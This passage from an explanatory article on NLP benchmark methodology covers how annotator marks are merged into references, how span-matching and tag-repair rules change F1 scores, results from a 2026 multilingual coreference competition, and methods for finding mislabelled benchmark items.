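| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% |

The model in the table is Mistral 7B, which is small and old by 2026 standards. Many of its answers matched neither version. Further training on correctly labelled examples made both Mistral and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model keep the original meaning more often, by 5 to 29 points, and didn't reliably make them follow the definitions.

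The test is harsh, since a person given a codebook with swapped definitions would probably suspect a misprint. Mishra and colleagues note that the test measures whether a model adopts a new pairing of labels and definitions, not whether it can apply a new boundary between categories. The results also don't hold everywhere. In the 2026 study *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, models confidently applied wrong definitions from the prompt.

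Labelled examples in the prompt had a stronger influence. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to match the swapped definitions, the models followed the new definitions much more often. Anyone who revises a codebook for a language model therefore has to relabel the examples too, or the old ones will make the model less likely to follow the new rules.

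## From several annotators' marks to one reference and one score

After the annotators finish, benchmark makers have to merge their marks into one reference and decide when a system's span counts as matching a reference span. Both steps can change a score by several points, even when the annotators, texts and systems stay the same.

### Merging by vote, by judgement or by default

Suppose three people mark the address in "Flat 2, 14 Mill Lane, Leith". The first marks "Flat 2, 14 Mill Lane", the second "14 Mill Lane, Leith" and the third "Mill Lane". If they vote on whole spans, no span gets two votes and the address drops out of the reference. If they vote word by word, the reference becomes "14 Mill Lane", which nobody marked.

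Adjudication avoids this because a person looks at the competing marks and picks or writes a sensible span, but that means rereading every disputed text. To save money, a project can adjudicate only some disputes and let software apply a default to the rest, such as keeping the marks of whichever annotator comes first in the file. Defaults matter most when a text has only two annotators, because any disagreement between them is a tie.

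### A benchmark that kept annotator A

In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) found such a default in a benchmark for detecting personal information, such as names and phone numbers. The benchmark contains 24,939 customer-service prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. Two people, A and B, independently marked nearly every prompt, and their marks differed on 41% of the prompts. A third pass served as adjudication and covered 65% to 85% of those disputes, depending on the language. In the remaining disputes, the software kept A's marks 98.7% of the time.

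This happened on 10.6% of all prompts and 16.5% of the Arabic ones, and no released description of the benchmark mentions it. When the third pass did settle a dispute, the result matched B slightly more often than A (42.3% against 38.5%), so the tilt towards A comes entirely from the default.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues also had a second reference, made by experts who annotated about a tenth of the prompts again from scratch. On these 2,628 prompts, the shipped reference exactly matched A's marks 83.4% of the time and B's 76.1%. The expert reference exactly matched each about 70.5% of the time. Kulshreshtha and colleagues then scored A's marks and B's marks against each reference, as if they were the outputs of two systems.

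| | F1, shipped reference | F1, expert reference | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All languages: A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 |
| All languages: B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 |
| All languages: A's lead | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 |
| Hindi: A | 90.29 | 82.74 | 7.55 |
| Hindi: B | 86.32 | 84.04 | 2.28 |
| Hindi: A's lead | 3.97 | −1.30 | 5.27 |

A's lead disappears under the expert reference. B moves ahead in Hindi, but its lead isn't statistically significant, so this result doesn't show that B did better work. The 5.27-point change in the Hindi gap is significant, as is the 2.95-point change across all languages.

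Much of this movement comes from scoring annotators against copies of their own marks. On 94.9% of the 2,628 prompts, the shipped reference is identical to A's marks or B's, which raises both scores, and A's more. Kulshreshtha and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 135 prompts where the reference matched neither annotator's marks, and the gap changed by only 0.10 points. That result is inconclusive because the margin of error was almost three points either way and these prompts are an unusual selection.

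A real system hasn't contributed to the reference, so it is unclear how much the default would affect it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues argue that the benchmark rewards any system whose boundaries resemble A's. This would be true only if A had consistent habits, but the records don't identify annotators, and "A" may stand for many people who happened to do the first pass. The study scored only human work and leaves open how large the effect on models would be.

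There are other reasons for caution. The authors work for Centific, the company whose annotation records they studied, and client contracts prevent them from releasing the prompts or labels, so nobody outside can check the figures. They couldn't confirm that the experts' sample was random. They found 11 items where the "expert" annotation was an exact copy of one annotator's marks. Under one way of handling duplicates, these items reversed the order of A and B in Chinese, so the authors removed them.

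The original and expert references differ in some way on 22% of prompts, but their spans agree at an F1 of 88 to 94, depending on the language. Kulshreshtha and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that roughly one gold label in five does not hold up under expert re-annotation.

### Are the disputes about boundaries?

When annotators A and B marked the same stretch of text, they gave it the same type 95.6% to 97.6% of the time, depending on the language. Kulshreshtha and colleagues conclude that annotators mostly disagree about boundaries, such as whether "Dr." is part of a name or a country code is part of a phone number. The data support only the claim that annotators rarely disagree about types. Overall F1 between the two annotators was 79.6, or 82.2 ignoring types, but the scoring doesn't distinguish a shifted boundary from a span that one annotator overlooked. Overlooked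 spans could account for a large share of the disagreements, since oversight caused most disagreements between annotators of the coreference corpus PreCo.

Merging types can also hide disagreement. Before release, the project merged 25 detailed types into 17, which put national identity numbers and tax identifiers into one class. An earlier internal analysis had found recurring confusion between two of the merged types. After the merge, the annotators appear to agree on them, which may have contributed to the high agreement on types.

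### The reference-sensitivity band

Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish a "reference-sensitivity band" beside the score, to show how far the choice of reference alone can move it. Let $F(s, G)$ be the F1 of output *s* against reference *G*, and let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be two defensible references for the same texts. The movement of one score is

$$\Delta_s = F(s, G_1) - F(s, G_2).$$

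To compute the band, researchers do the following:

1. Score each output against both references and calculate Δ.
2. Draw texts at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, and calculate Δ again. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.
3. Take the upper end of the interval for the output that moved most.

For A, the interval runs from 3.23 to 6.27, so the band is 6.3 points. Using B's movement instead gives a band of 3.4 points. The authors warn that the band isn't a significance threshold, that they picked the largest movement after seeing the results, and that A's partial authorship of the reference inflates it.

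The band also answers a different question from the one most readers of a leaderboard ask. It describes how far one score moves, while a ranking depends on the gap between two scores. That gap changes by

$$\Delta_A - \Delta_B = 4.95 - 2.00 = 2.95.$$

If both outputs had moved by 4.95 points, the band would still be 6.3, but their order would not have changed. The change in the gap, with its own interval (1.97 to 3.87 here), is therefore the better measure for comparing systems. Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend publishing it as well.

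A project can compute both figures without new annotation if it already has two references and has kept the separate marks. An even simpler check is to count how often the reference exactly matches each annotator's marks, which takes a couple of lines of code and would have revealed the default in this benchmark.

### The same annotator two weeks later

Keeping one annotator's marks would be easier to defend if that person always gave the same answer. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to label the same items twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks, with 50 items each, were spotting offensive language, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether an expression refers to something. Sixteen people completed both rounds.

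| Task | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with own earlier answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Reference | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators contradicted themselves on about 26% of the items and each other on about 33%. Most of the disagreement between two annotators could therefore arise even if one person had labelled the items twice. The items were harder than usual because the researchers chose ones on which the original annotators had disagreed, so self-agreement on a whole dataset would probably be higher. The tasks also used fixed categories, and the rates might differ when annotators mark span boundaries.

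Few researchers check whether annotators give the same answer when they label an item twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that report this kind of consistency, more than half of them on machine translation. Many of these repeated the items within one session, when people may still remember their first answer. Two earlier studies that varied the interval found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

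Abercrombie and colleagues suggest using the two kinds of agreement together to work out why labels differ:

| | Annotators agree with each other | Annotators disagree with each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They repeat their own answers | a clear item | a real difference of opinion |
| They change their own answers | shared errors, or values that have shifted over time | an ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work |

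The idea is sensible, but their own test didn't confirm it. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their judgements weren't significantly related to the items' agreement figures. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other (κ between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task).

### When disagreement is worth keeping

Many researchers now think that for some tasks different answers can be equally valid, and that merging them erases minority views. Barbara Plank (2022) calls such differences "human label variation". The case for keeping them is strong when the goal is to learn what people find offensive, and soft labels are one way to preserve them.

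The case for preserving disagreement is weaker for boundaries. A dispute over whether "Dr." belongs to a name involves no points of view that need protecting, and a company that removes personal details from documents needs one answer, which a written rule can supply. Some disputes in the same benchmark could still be real differences of opinion, for example over whether a job title identifies someone in a small village.

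If annotator A marks the job title and annotator B doesn't, two marks per text can't show whether they hold different views or one of them made a mistake and would answer differently in two weeks. Keeping both annotators' marks at least lets later researchers investigate the disagreement, which they can't do once only A's marks remain.

### One output, five scores

Matching rules also involve choices. Suppose a system reads "Dr. Anna Berg of the University of Lagos met Omar Haddad in Oslo". The reference and the system's output each have four spans:

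- Reference: [Dr. Anna Berg] PER, [University of Lagos] ORG, [Omar Haddad] PER, [Oslo] LOC
- Output: [Anna Berg] PER, [Lagos] LOC, [Omar Haddad] PER, [Oslo] ORG

| Rule | What a match requires | Spans that match | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | same boundaries, same type | Haddad | 0.25 |
| Boundaries only | same boundaries | Haddad, Oslo | 0.50 |
| Type match | some overlap, same type | Berg, Haddad | 0.50 |
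| Head match | same main word | Berg, Haddad, Oslo | 0.75 |
| Partial match | some overlap | all four | 1.00 |

Partial match gives the system credit for finding the university when it had only found the city. Head match avoids this mistake because the main word of "University of Lagos" is "University". (The table takes the surname as the main word of a person's name.)

The names of the rules vary between papers. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) uses four rules, calling the strictest "Strict" and using "Exact" for boundaries only. An "exact" F1 from that paper is therefore a different measure from an "exact" F1 on CoNLL-2003.

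Looser matching rules can get complicated. *FRaN-X* (2025), which describes a tool for exploring how texts frame people and groups, lets a span match the reference in six ways. For example, the span can be an acronym of the reference span, contain it, or share at least 67% of its words. Between 15% and 25% of all matches come only from these looser rules.

*Beyond Exact Match* (2026), a paper on extracting product details, slides the system's answer along the reference text and scores the best match from 0 to 100, with 80 as the pass mark. "Fiji" gets 100 against "Fiji Natural Artesian Water", as intended, but so does "art", because those letters occur in "Artesian".

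The order in which a program compares items can change the score. If one answer could match either of two reference items and the program takes the first match it finds, a different order can leave a different item unmatched. The developers of the scorer in *Ranked by the Matcher* (2026), an audit of systems that extract facts from cybersecurity reports, found that the order changed at random between runs and moved F1 by up to 0.0012 on identical inputs. They fixed this by sorting the items first. The effect is tiny, but without the fix, two people could run the same program on the same files and publish different numbers.

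The choice between strict and lenient rules matters far more. For one group of tasks in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), average F1 was 20.7 under strict matching, 42.7 under a medium rule and 71.3 under a lenient one. The paper interprets this as a sign that many errors are near misses, which is reasonable if a person reads the extracted text. But the benchmark also requires final answers that are exact counts or filtered lists, and a lenient score on the intermediate steps doesn't show that those answers are right. For one set of questions, the score was 39.0 under all three rules.

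A benchmark may also report a matching rule that its scoring code doesn't apply. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that their benchmark's original code located each predicted span by searching for an identical string. Partly overlapping spans could almost never pass that search, so "partial match" and exact match gave identical scores in all 24 sets of results. Readers could not have noticed the problem without reading the code.

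### Matching on the essential words

Coreference researchers have long wanted a scoring rule that allows trivial boundary errors without accepting every overlap. In OntoNotes, the sentence "This News Corp. has an extensive presence, of course in this country" is followed by one that begins with "That presence". The gold mention is "an extensive presence". A system that returns "an extensive presence, of course in this country" and links it to "That presence" has found the right antecedent, yet exact match penalizes it as heavily as a system that links "That presence" to "This News Corp."

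The Message Understanding Conferences dealt with this by having annotators mark two spans per mention: the longest acceptable one and the shortest one that still identifies it. A system's mention counted if it contained the shortest span and stayed within the longest. That rule wouldn't help here, because the system's mention is longer than the longest acceptable span. Marking two spans also takes more work, and the makers of larger corpora such as OntoNotes dropped it.

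*Using Automatically Extracted Minimum Spans to Disentangle Coreference Evaluation from Boundary Detection* (Moosavi, Born and colleagues, 2019) presents MINA, an algorithm that finds the short spans automatically. It starts from a tree of the sentence's grammatical structure. For a noun-phrase mention, it works down from the top of the tree, skips attached phrases such as "in this country", and keeps the noun material closest to the top. This reduces both the gold mention and the system's mention to "an extensive presence", so they match.

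Moosavi and colleagues compared the results with short spans that experts had marked in three corpora. MINA's span contained the experts' span for 93% to 98% of mentions, and the single head word did so for 91% to 94%. The comparison slightly favours MINA because its spans average about two words, and a longer span is more likely to contain the experts' span. But MINA has a clear advantage for phrases such as "John and Mary", where a single head word can make the pair look identical to one of its members.

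They then rescored eight systems on the OntoNotes test set. Scores rose by 0.5 to 2.0 points, and only two systems swapped ranks. The changes were larger on WikiCoref, a set of Wikipedia articles annotated under the same guidelines, where they rescored six systems trained on OntoNotes.

| System | Full span | MINA span | Head word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues (2018) | 57.89 | 59.90 | 61.33 |
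| Lee and colleagues (2017), several models combined | 53.63 | 55.03 | 56.80 |
| Deep-coref, ranking version | 52.90 | 55.16 | 57.13 |
| Stanford rule-based system | 51.78 | 53.79 | 57.10 |
| Deep-coref, reinforcement learning version | 50.73 | 54.26 | 57.16 |
| Lee and colleagues (2017), single model | 50.38 | 52.16 | 54.02 |

Moosavi and colleagues call the rankings very different, which is too strong. The best and worst systems keep their places under every rule, and the four in between are within 0.4 points of each other when scored by head word. The fifth system in the table gains so much because many of its errors on unfamiliar text were a comma at the end of a mention or a missing quotation mark, so part of its score had depended on punctuation. In one case it included an extra word, returning "Pierce College sheltered" for "Pierce College".

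### Repairing broken tag sequences

Many name-finding programs give each word a tag, and a scoring program turns the tags into spans. In the common BIO scheme, a B tag opens a name, an I tag continues it, and O marks a word outside any name. "Anna Berg" gets B-PER and I-PER. A name-finding program can also produce an invalid sequence, such as an I tag with no B before it, unless its design prevents this. The scoring program then has to assume which spans the sequence represents.

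*SeqScore* (Palen-Michel, Holley and Lignos, 2021) gives an example from CoNLL-2003, "the Russian Duma", where the correct names are "Russian" (MISC) and "Duma" (ORG). If a system tags these two words B-MISC and I-ORG, the second tag is invalid because it continues a name of a different type.

| What the scorer does | Names it counts | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treats the stray I as a B (the official CoNLL script) | Russian MISC, Duma ORG | 1 |
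| Discards the stray tag | Russian MISC | 0.67 |
| Joins the words and uses the last type (the Stanza toolkit) | Russian Duma ORG | 0 |

None of these repairs is wrong in itself. Discarding gives a lower score here but usually gives a higher one, and Lignos and Kamyab (2020) explain why in *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*. A system that has often seen "Jones" as a surname but never "Charity" as a first name may tag "Charity Jones" as O and I-PER. The CoNLL repair turns this into a person called "Jones", which adds both a wrong answer and a missed name. Discarding the tag adds only a missed name.

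Lignos and Kamyab found the problem when they couldn't reproduce the results of NCRF++, a popular toolkit. Their own versions of its models kept scoring lower, and two other projects in their lab had run into the same thing. The cause was the toolkit's built-in scorer, which discards many invalid tags without documenting it. On identical outputs for CoNLL-2003, it gave F1 scores about half a point higher than a scorer that follows the CoNLL script, which is more than the gap between the two best English systems in the original competition. The difference between the scorers almost vanished for models with a final layer that learns which tags can follow each other.

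Palen-Michel and colleagues repeated the comparison with two multilingual models on news in ten African languages. Discarding gave the higher score in all 19 combinations of model and language, which is hard to attribute to chance. The difference was 0.61 points on average and 1.27 at most. Only four of the differences were significant on their own, but they used a test that does not account for both scores coming from the same outputs.

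Some gold labels also contain invalid sequences. Palen-Michel and colleagues found three in the Spanish CoNLL data and ten in the original German data. A scorer that discards them removes names from the reference, so two research teams can end up with slightly different gold labels without knowing it. Automatic repair can also introduce errors. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), a standardised collection of name datasets in more than 50 languages, corrected 108 invalid sequences by program and 32 in a Galician dataset by hand. The program would have got 14 of those 32 wrong.

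Researchers could avoid most of the confusion by naming their scorer and repair rule, but many don't. Younes (2025) notes in *DeformAr*, a thesis on finding names in Arabic and English, that even the papers introducing BERT and its Arabic counterpart AraBERT specify neither for their name-finding results.

### The 2026 coreference competition

Generative language models create a newer version of the repair problem, because they write out the whole text with markers around the mentions and sometimes leave a marker unclosed or change a word. The organisers of a yearly coreference competition, who describe the latest round in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, provide a program that closes open mentions and aligns the output with the original text, word by word. A public tool at least lets everyone apply the same repairs.

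The 2026 competition covered 27 datasets in 19 languages. Its main score was the CoNLL score averaged over the datasets, with head match and without singletons (entities mentioned only once). The organisers also published scores under other rules.

| System | Main score | With exact match | With singletons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CorPipeEnsemble | 77.11 | 74.07 | 79.11 |
| LLM-LatticeNLP | 74.32 | 41.83 | 76.09 |
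| LLM-UWB | 73.83 | 40.76 | 75.59 |
| LLM-PortNLP | 68.69 | 65.30 | 70.98 |
| DAggerCoref | 67.56 | 37.63 | 58.75 |
| Stanza | 67.00 | 63.32 | 68.53 |
| Organisers' baseline | 54.54 | 52.96 | 47.45 |

Three systems, LLM-LatticeNLP, LLM-UWB and DAggerCoref, lose roughly 30 to 33 points under exact match. They mark only the head word of each mention, which doesn't lower their main score because that score ignores the other words. They still get about 40 under exact match because many mentions, such as pronouns, are one word long. LLM-PortNLP would be a much better choice for a user who needs whole phrases, for example to highlight them in a document, although it is more than five points behind the first two on the main score.

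The choice of rule also affects the competition's headline finding that systems built on large language models now trail the best specialised system by less than 3 points, down from 13 a year earlier. Under exact match, the best of these systems trails by almost 9 points. The organisers used the same main rule in both years, so the smaller gap reflects real progress, specifically at finding and linking head words.

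Counting singletons reverses one close result. DAggerCoref beats Stanza by half a point on the main score but loses by almost 10 when singletons count, because DAggerCoref doesn't predict them. The baseline drops 7 points for the same reason.

One entry, LLM-Landcore, prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 with detailed instructions and up to three examples from each dataset, without training it. It scored 46.19, below the baseline, and lost another 5.7 points under exact match, more than any trained neural system that marks whole phrases did. This is consistent with name recognition, where prompted models often find the right name but mark its boundaries wrongly. Haiku is the smallest model in its family, so the result is weak evidence of what stronger models could do.

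Some mentions have no words to match. In Spanish or Czech, a speaker can leave out a subject pronoun because the verb makes it clear, and several datasets mark these missing pronouns as mentions. The scorer pairs the missing pronouns a system predicts with the gold ones by their grammatical role in the sentence. Scores on these pronouns depend heavily on how each project annotated them. In the two Hungarian datasets, LLM-UWB beat CorPipeEnsemble on missing pronouns by about 9 points in one and narrowly lost to it in the other.

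The lowest score in the competition, the baseline's 6.8 on CorefLat, came from a flaw in the data. CorefLat, a set of Latin texts by Caesar, Augustine, Plautus and Seneca, records coreference as links between pairs of mentions and, for certain mentions, as ready-made groups. The program that converted it to the common format handled only the links, so part of the gold annotation was missing from both the training and the test data. The organisers found the error after the competition, and once they had fixed the converter, the baseline reached about 37 in a preliminary run.

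A 30-point error on one dataset moves an average over 27 datasets by only about 1.1 points, so it barely showed in the overall score. The faulty data affected the other systems less, but the winner, CorPipeEnsemble, also had its lowest score, 62.6, on the Latin texts.

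## Finding wrong labels and off-target items in an existing benchmark

Anyone who can read a benchmark's items can look for faults like the one in the Latin data before relying on its scores. Some labels are wrong by the benchmark's own guidelines. Other items are labeled correctly under the guidelines but aren't what the user wants to measure, like the "in" of "in July" in a test of metaphor. Programs can help find wrong labels, but finding off-target items requires a person to decide what the test should measure.

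### Measuring composition with a random sample

A composition audit estimates what share of the items are target items. It goes as follows:

1. Write the target down in one sentence, for example "a metaphor whose figurative sense isn't in the dictionary".
2. Draw a random sample of gold items from the part of the data that systems are scored on. Sample single spans, because spans from the same document tend to resemble each other.
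3. Have two people independently sort the items into target, non-target and undecidable, without seeing any system's output.
4. Calculate their agreement, then have them discuss the differences. Items they can't settle stay undecidable.
5. Report each share with its interval, and publish the sorted items.

Suppose 60 of 200 items turn out to be non-target. With *p* the share and *n* the sample size, the 95% interval is approximately

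$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.30 \pm 0.064,$$

or about 24% to 36%. An interval half as wide would take 800 items. If another 20 items are undecidable, the non-target share in the sample is somewhere between 30% and 40%, and the audit should give both figures.

The auditor then scores systems separately on the sorted items. In this invented example, a system finds 124 of the 200.

| Items in the sample | Number | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
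| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 140 | 70 | 50% | 42% to 58% |
| Non-target | 60 | 54 | 90% | 82% to 98% |
| All | 200 | 124 | 62% | 55% to 69% |

A user who cares only about target items should expect a recall of about 50%. Estimating precision requires a second sample, drawn from the system's output and sorted in the same way. If a simple rule, such as one based on word class, can sort the items, the auditor can skip sampling and rescore the whole benchmark.

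Rare targets need a larger sample. Only about 2.6% of the metaphors in the VUA test set are novel by the dictionary definition, so a sample of 200 metaphors would contain about five novel ones. Checking a sample of gold items also can't uncover items the annotators failed to mark. Finding those requires reading randomly chosen passages in full.

The same sample can be used to estimate the share of wrong labels. Klie and colleagues, who surveyed 591 dataset papers, strongly recommend that dataset makers do this before release. They report that the samples people use are often too small to support a conclusion.

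### Programs that search for wrong labels

A random sample shows how many labels are wrong but finds only a few of them. To find more, researchers use programs that flag suspicious labels for a person to check. In *Annotation Error Detection*, Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) reimplemented 18 such methods and compared them on nine English datasets with known errors.

| Family | What makes a label suspicious | Result in the comparison |
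| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | the same words have another label elsewhere | few false alarms for the strictest version, but it misses most errors unless wording repeats |
| Model confidence | a model predicts another label, or gives the gold label a low probability | mostly among the best |
| Training behaviour | a model has trouble learning the label | about as good as model confidence, with only one training run |
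| Similar meaning | items close to it in a model's vector space have other labels | poor on most datasets |
| Several models | most of a group of different models disagree with the label | among the best |

Retag, one of the simplest methods, had the best average F1 among those that give a yes-or-no verdict. It splits the data into ten parts, trains a model on nine, has it label the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been labelled. It then flags every gold label that differs from the model's. Training once on all the data would take a tenth of the compute, but the model then repeats the label errors it has memorised, which lowered Retag's recall by 30 points on CoNLL-2003.

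The methods work much better on artificial errors than on real ones. Several were almost perfect on a set of travel queries in which Klie and colleagues had changed 5% of the labels at random. On CoNLL-2003, where human annotators had made the errors, the best F1 was 0.32. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, offer a likely reason. They trained a name recogniser on labels with the original annotators' errors, and again on labels with about as many simulated errors. It scored 89.8 with the real errors, 93.7 with the simulated ones and 94.0 with clean labels. Models mostly ignore random mistakes but learn plausible ones, and a model that has learned a mistake won't flag it.

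Klie and colleagues examined the 293 errors in their CoNLL-2003 data. More than half were hard, meaning fewer than a quarter of the methods found them. About three quarters of the hard ones were inconsistencies, where similar cases have different labels. In one article, "Wimbledon" is labeled a location in the text and miscellaneous in the headline. The table shows what four methods found among the 78 errors of medium difficulty.

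| Method | Plain errors found | Inconsistencies found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low probability for the gold label | 94% | 36% |
| Retag | 82% | 31% |
| Neighbours with similar meaning | 22% | 44% |
| Same words, different labels | 0% | 63% |

It therefore makes sense to combine a model with a plain search for words whose label varies, as Klie and colleagues suggest.

Most of the inconsistencies involve sports teams, and some of these labels, such as the one for Japan's football team, follow the original guidelines. A model trained on labels that follow a rule will usually follow it too, so its predictions match the gold labels. An auditor therefore has to read the guidelines to find such rules.

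### Why spans are harder

When each text has one label, the program only has to compare the gold label with the predicted one, but with spans it first has to work out which spans to compare. Klie and colleagues pair each gold span with the prediction that overlaps it most. If the gold span is "New York City" and the model returns "York" and "New York", they pair it with "New York". They then check only the type and leave boundary errors to future work. They also drop predicted spans that overlap no gold span, even though these spans could reveal names the annotators missed.

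The most common kind of labeling error depends on who annotated the data. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several sets of labels for the same news stories with the corrected CleanCoNLL labels. Names the annotators failed to label made up 62% of the errors in crowd workers' labels but only 10% in the original expert labels, where 74% of the errors were wrong types. Some of those "wrong types" were correct under the original rules, because CleanCoNLL changed the rule for national teams. A method that checks only types would miss most of the crowd workers' errors.

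### Comparing strong and weak models

When many systems have already taken a benchmark, an auditor can search for errors without training anything. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, each of which asks a model to choose between given answers. Item response theory is a way of analysing exams. It gives each test taker an ability and each question its own curve. Here the chance that model *m* matches the gold answer on item *i* is

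$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big),$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, $c_i$ is the floor that guessing provides, and $d_i$ is the ceiling that a very strong model would reach.

Stronger models match the gold answer more often on hard items with correct labels, but less often on mislabelled items, because they find the true answer. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag it if the second fit is better. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled.

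Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the gold label did nearly as well, with 91.5% of the top 200 mislabelled. Ranking by disagreement among all models gave 73.5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from giving strong models more weight. However, GPT-5.4 decided which items were mislabelled by combining the judgements of several strong models, so strong models supplied both the flags and most of the evidence that the flags were right.

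Item response theory was among the worst methods in Klie and colleagues' comparison, which had only four to seven models per task. They suspected that the method needed more models. Land and Bikel's results support that, though they used multiple-choice items and a different version of the test.

### Cross-checking: hiding the names

A model that has seen "Japan" labelled as a location a hundred times will label it that way again, whatever the sentence. Cross-checking removes this information. Wang and colleagues devised it so that suspicious sentences would count for less in training, and Rücker and Akbik adapted it to correct all of CoNLL-2003:

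1. List every distinct name in the corpus, ignoring its label, and divide the list at random into 20 groups of about 500.
2. Take one group and set aside every sentence that contains any of its names.
3. Train a model on the remaining sentences.
4. Have the model label the sentences set aside, and flag every difference from the gold labels.
5. Repeat this for the other 19 groups.
6. Have a person look at each flag in its context and decide on a label. Then start again with the corrected corpus.

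The model has to label a name it did not see in training from its spelling and context, so the check can still flag a name that annotators mislabelled the same way everywhere. Rücker and Akbik ran three rounds of this check.

| Round | What the model predicted | Flagged | Changed after inspection | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | boundaries and types | 1,020 annotations | 521 | 51% |
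| 2 | types only | 709 annotations | 98 | 14% |
| 3 | boundaries only | 726 sentences | 450 | 62% |

By the second round, most of the wrong types that this method can catch were presumably gone. The third round has a higher yield partly because a whole sentence counts as changed if one boundary moved. In total, people made about 2,500 decisions for a corpus of about 35,000 names, far fewer than if they had checked every name, but the method required training 60 models.

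The yield also depends on who inspects the flags. Wang and colleagues checked 100 flagged sentences and found real mistakes in 27. Rücker and Akbik inspected the flags themselves, and chose to see which label was the old one and which came from the model so that they could spot patterns. When they saw from the flags that some time zones such as "GMT" had labels and others didn't, they wrote a rule and applied it throughout the corpus. They acknowledge that knowing where each label came from may have inclined them to change a label in doubtful cases.

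Cross-checking hides names from the model but not sentence patterns. A model could learn from the word "AT" that home and visiting teams in fixture lists get different types, and apply this to teams it has never seen, so cross-checking would probably flag few of these labels.

### The bias in checking only disagreements

In all of these methods, people check the items where a model and the gold label differ. This finds errors efficiently but gives a distorted picture of the benchmark.

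Suppose a system matches the gold label on 850 of 1,000 items. Auditors check the other 150, find 60 wrong gold labels, and see that the system had the right answer on 50 of these. Its score rises from 85% to 90%. But the gold label is also wrong on 30 of the 850 matching items, so the system's answers there are wrong too. The auditors didn't check those items, so the system keeps credit for them, though its true score is 87%. Checking only the items where one system disagrees with the gold label can never lower that system's score. It can also put rival systems at a disadvantage, because they get no credit for correct answers on items where that system and the gold label are both wrong.

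The share of wrong labels among flagged items measures the precision of the flags, not the benchmark's error rate. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity question sets, flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same non-gold answer. An automated check against official sources rejected the gold label for 23.8% of about 1,000 flagged questions and upheld it for 65.4%. The audit correctly presents the 23.8% as precision. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, began with questions on which one system's confident answers had been marked wrong. It states that the error rate of the whole set remains unmeasured.

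The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged items too. In the example above, if a sample of 200 of the 850 unflagged items contains 7 wrong labels, the estimate for all 850 is about 30. Adding the 60 found among the flagged items gives about 90 wrong labels, or 9% of the benchmark, with an interval of roughly 7% to 12%.

Unflagged items can contain many errors even when their error rate is low. In Land and Bikel's data, 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items were mislabelled or had no single best answer. That is about 550 problem items, compared with about 700 among the flagged ones.

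The same bias affected the comparison of detection methods. Klie and colleagues used corrected CoNLL-2003 labels from an earlier team, which had found the errors with a method called Projection Ensemble. That method found 65% of the hard plain errors, and no other found more than 17%. It may be a good method, but most errors it missed the first time count as correct labels in this test.

Benchmarks built from items that models get wrong have a related problem, because a model can "fail" an item whose label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that selecting items this way raises the share of label errors in image benchmarks. The judging models it used to find these errors missed about a third of those that a human annotator found. The set of metaphors that RoBERTa confused, described earlier, carries the same risk of label errors.

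*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrects items in datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. The annotators made the corrections without seeing the answers of the models under evaluation. The paper advises anyone who uses its flagging strategy on new data to test it on a small sample first, because the strategy only works if language models rarely flag correct formulas.

### Annotating again from scratch

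Instead of checking only flagged items, people can label everything again, preferably without seeing the old labels. This can also find the mistakes that models share, but it takes much more work. In Wang and colleagues' recheck of the CoNLL-2003 test set, where two people read every sentence, it took about 37 readings to correct one sentence. With the flags from cross-checking, it took about four.

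New annotators also bring their own conventions, as the corrections of CoNLL-2003 showed. Users can't tell from the labels alone which changes fix mistakes and which follow a new rule. An auditor can address this by keeping the original guidelines and recording a reason for each change: the old label broke a rule, the rules didn't cover the case, or the auditor adopted a new rule. Users can then undo the changes that follow new rules.

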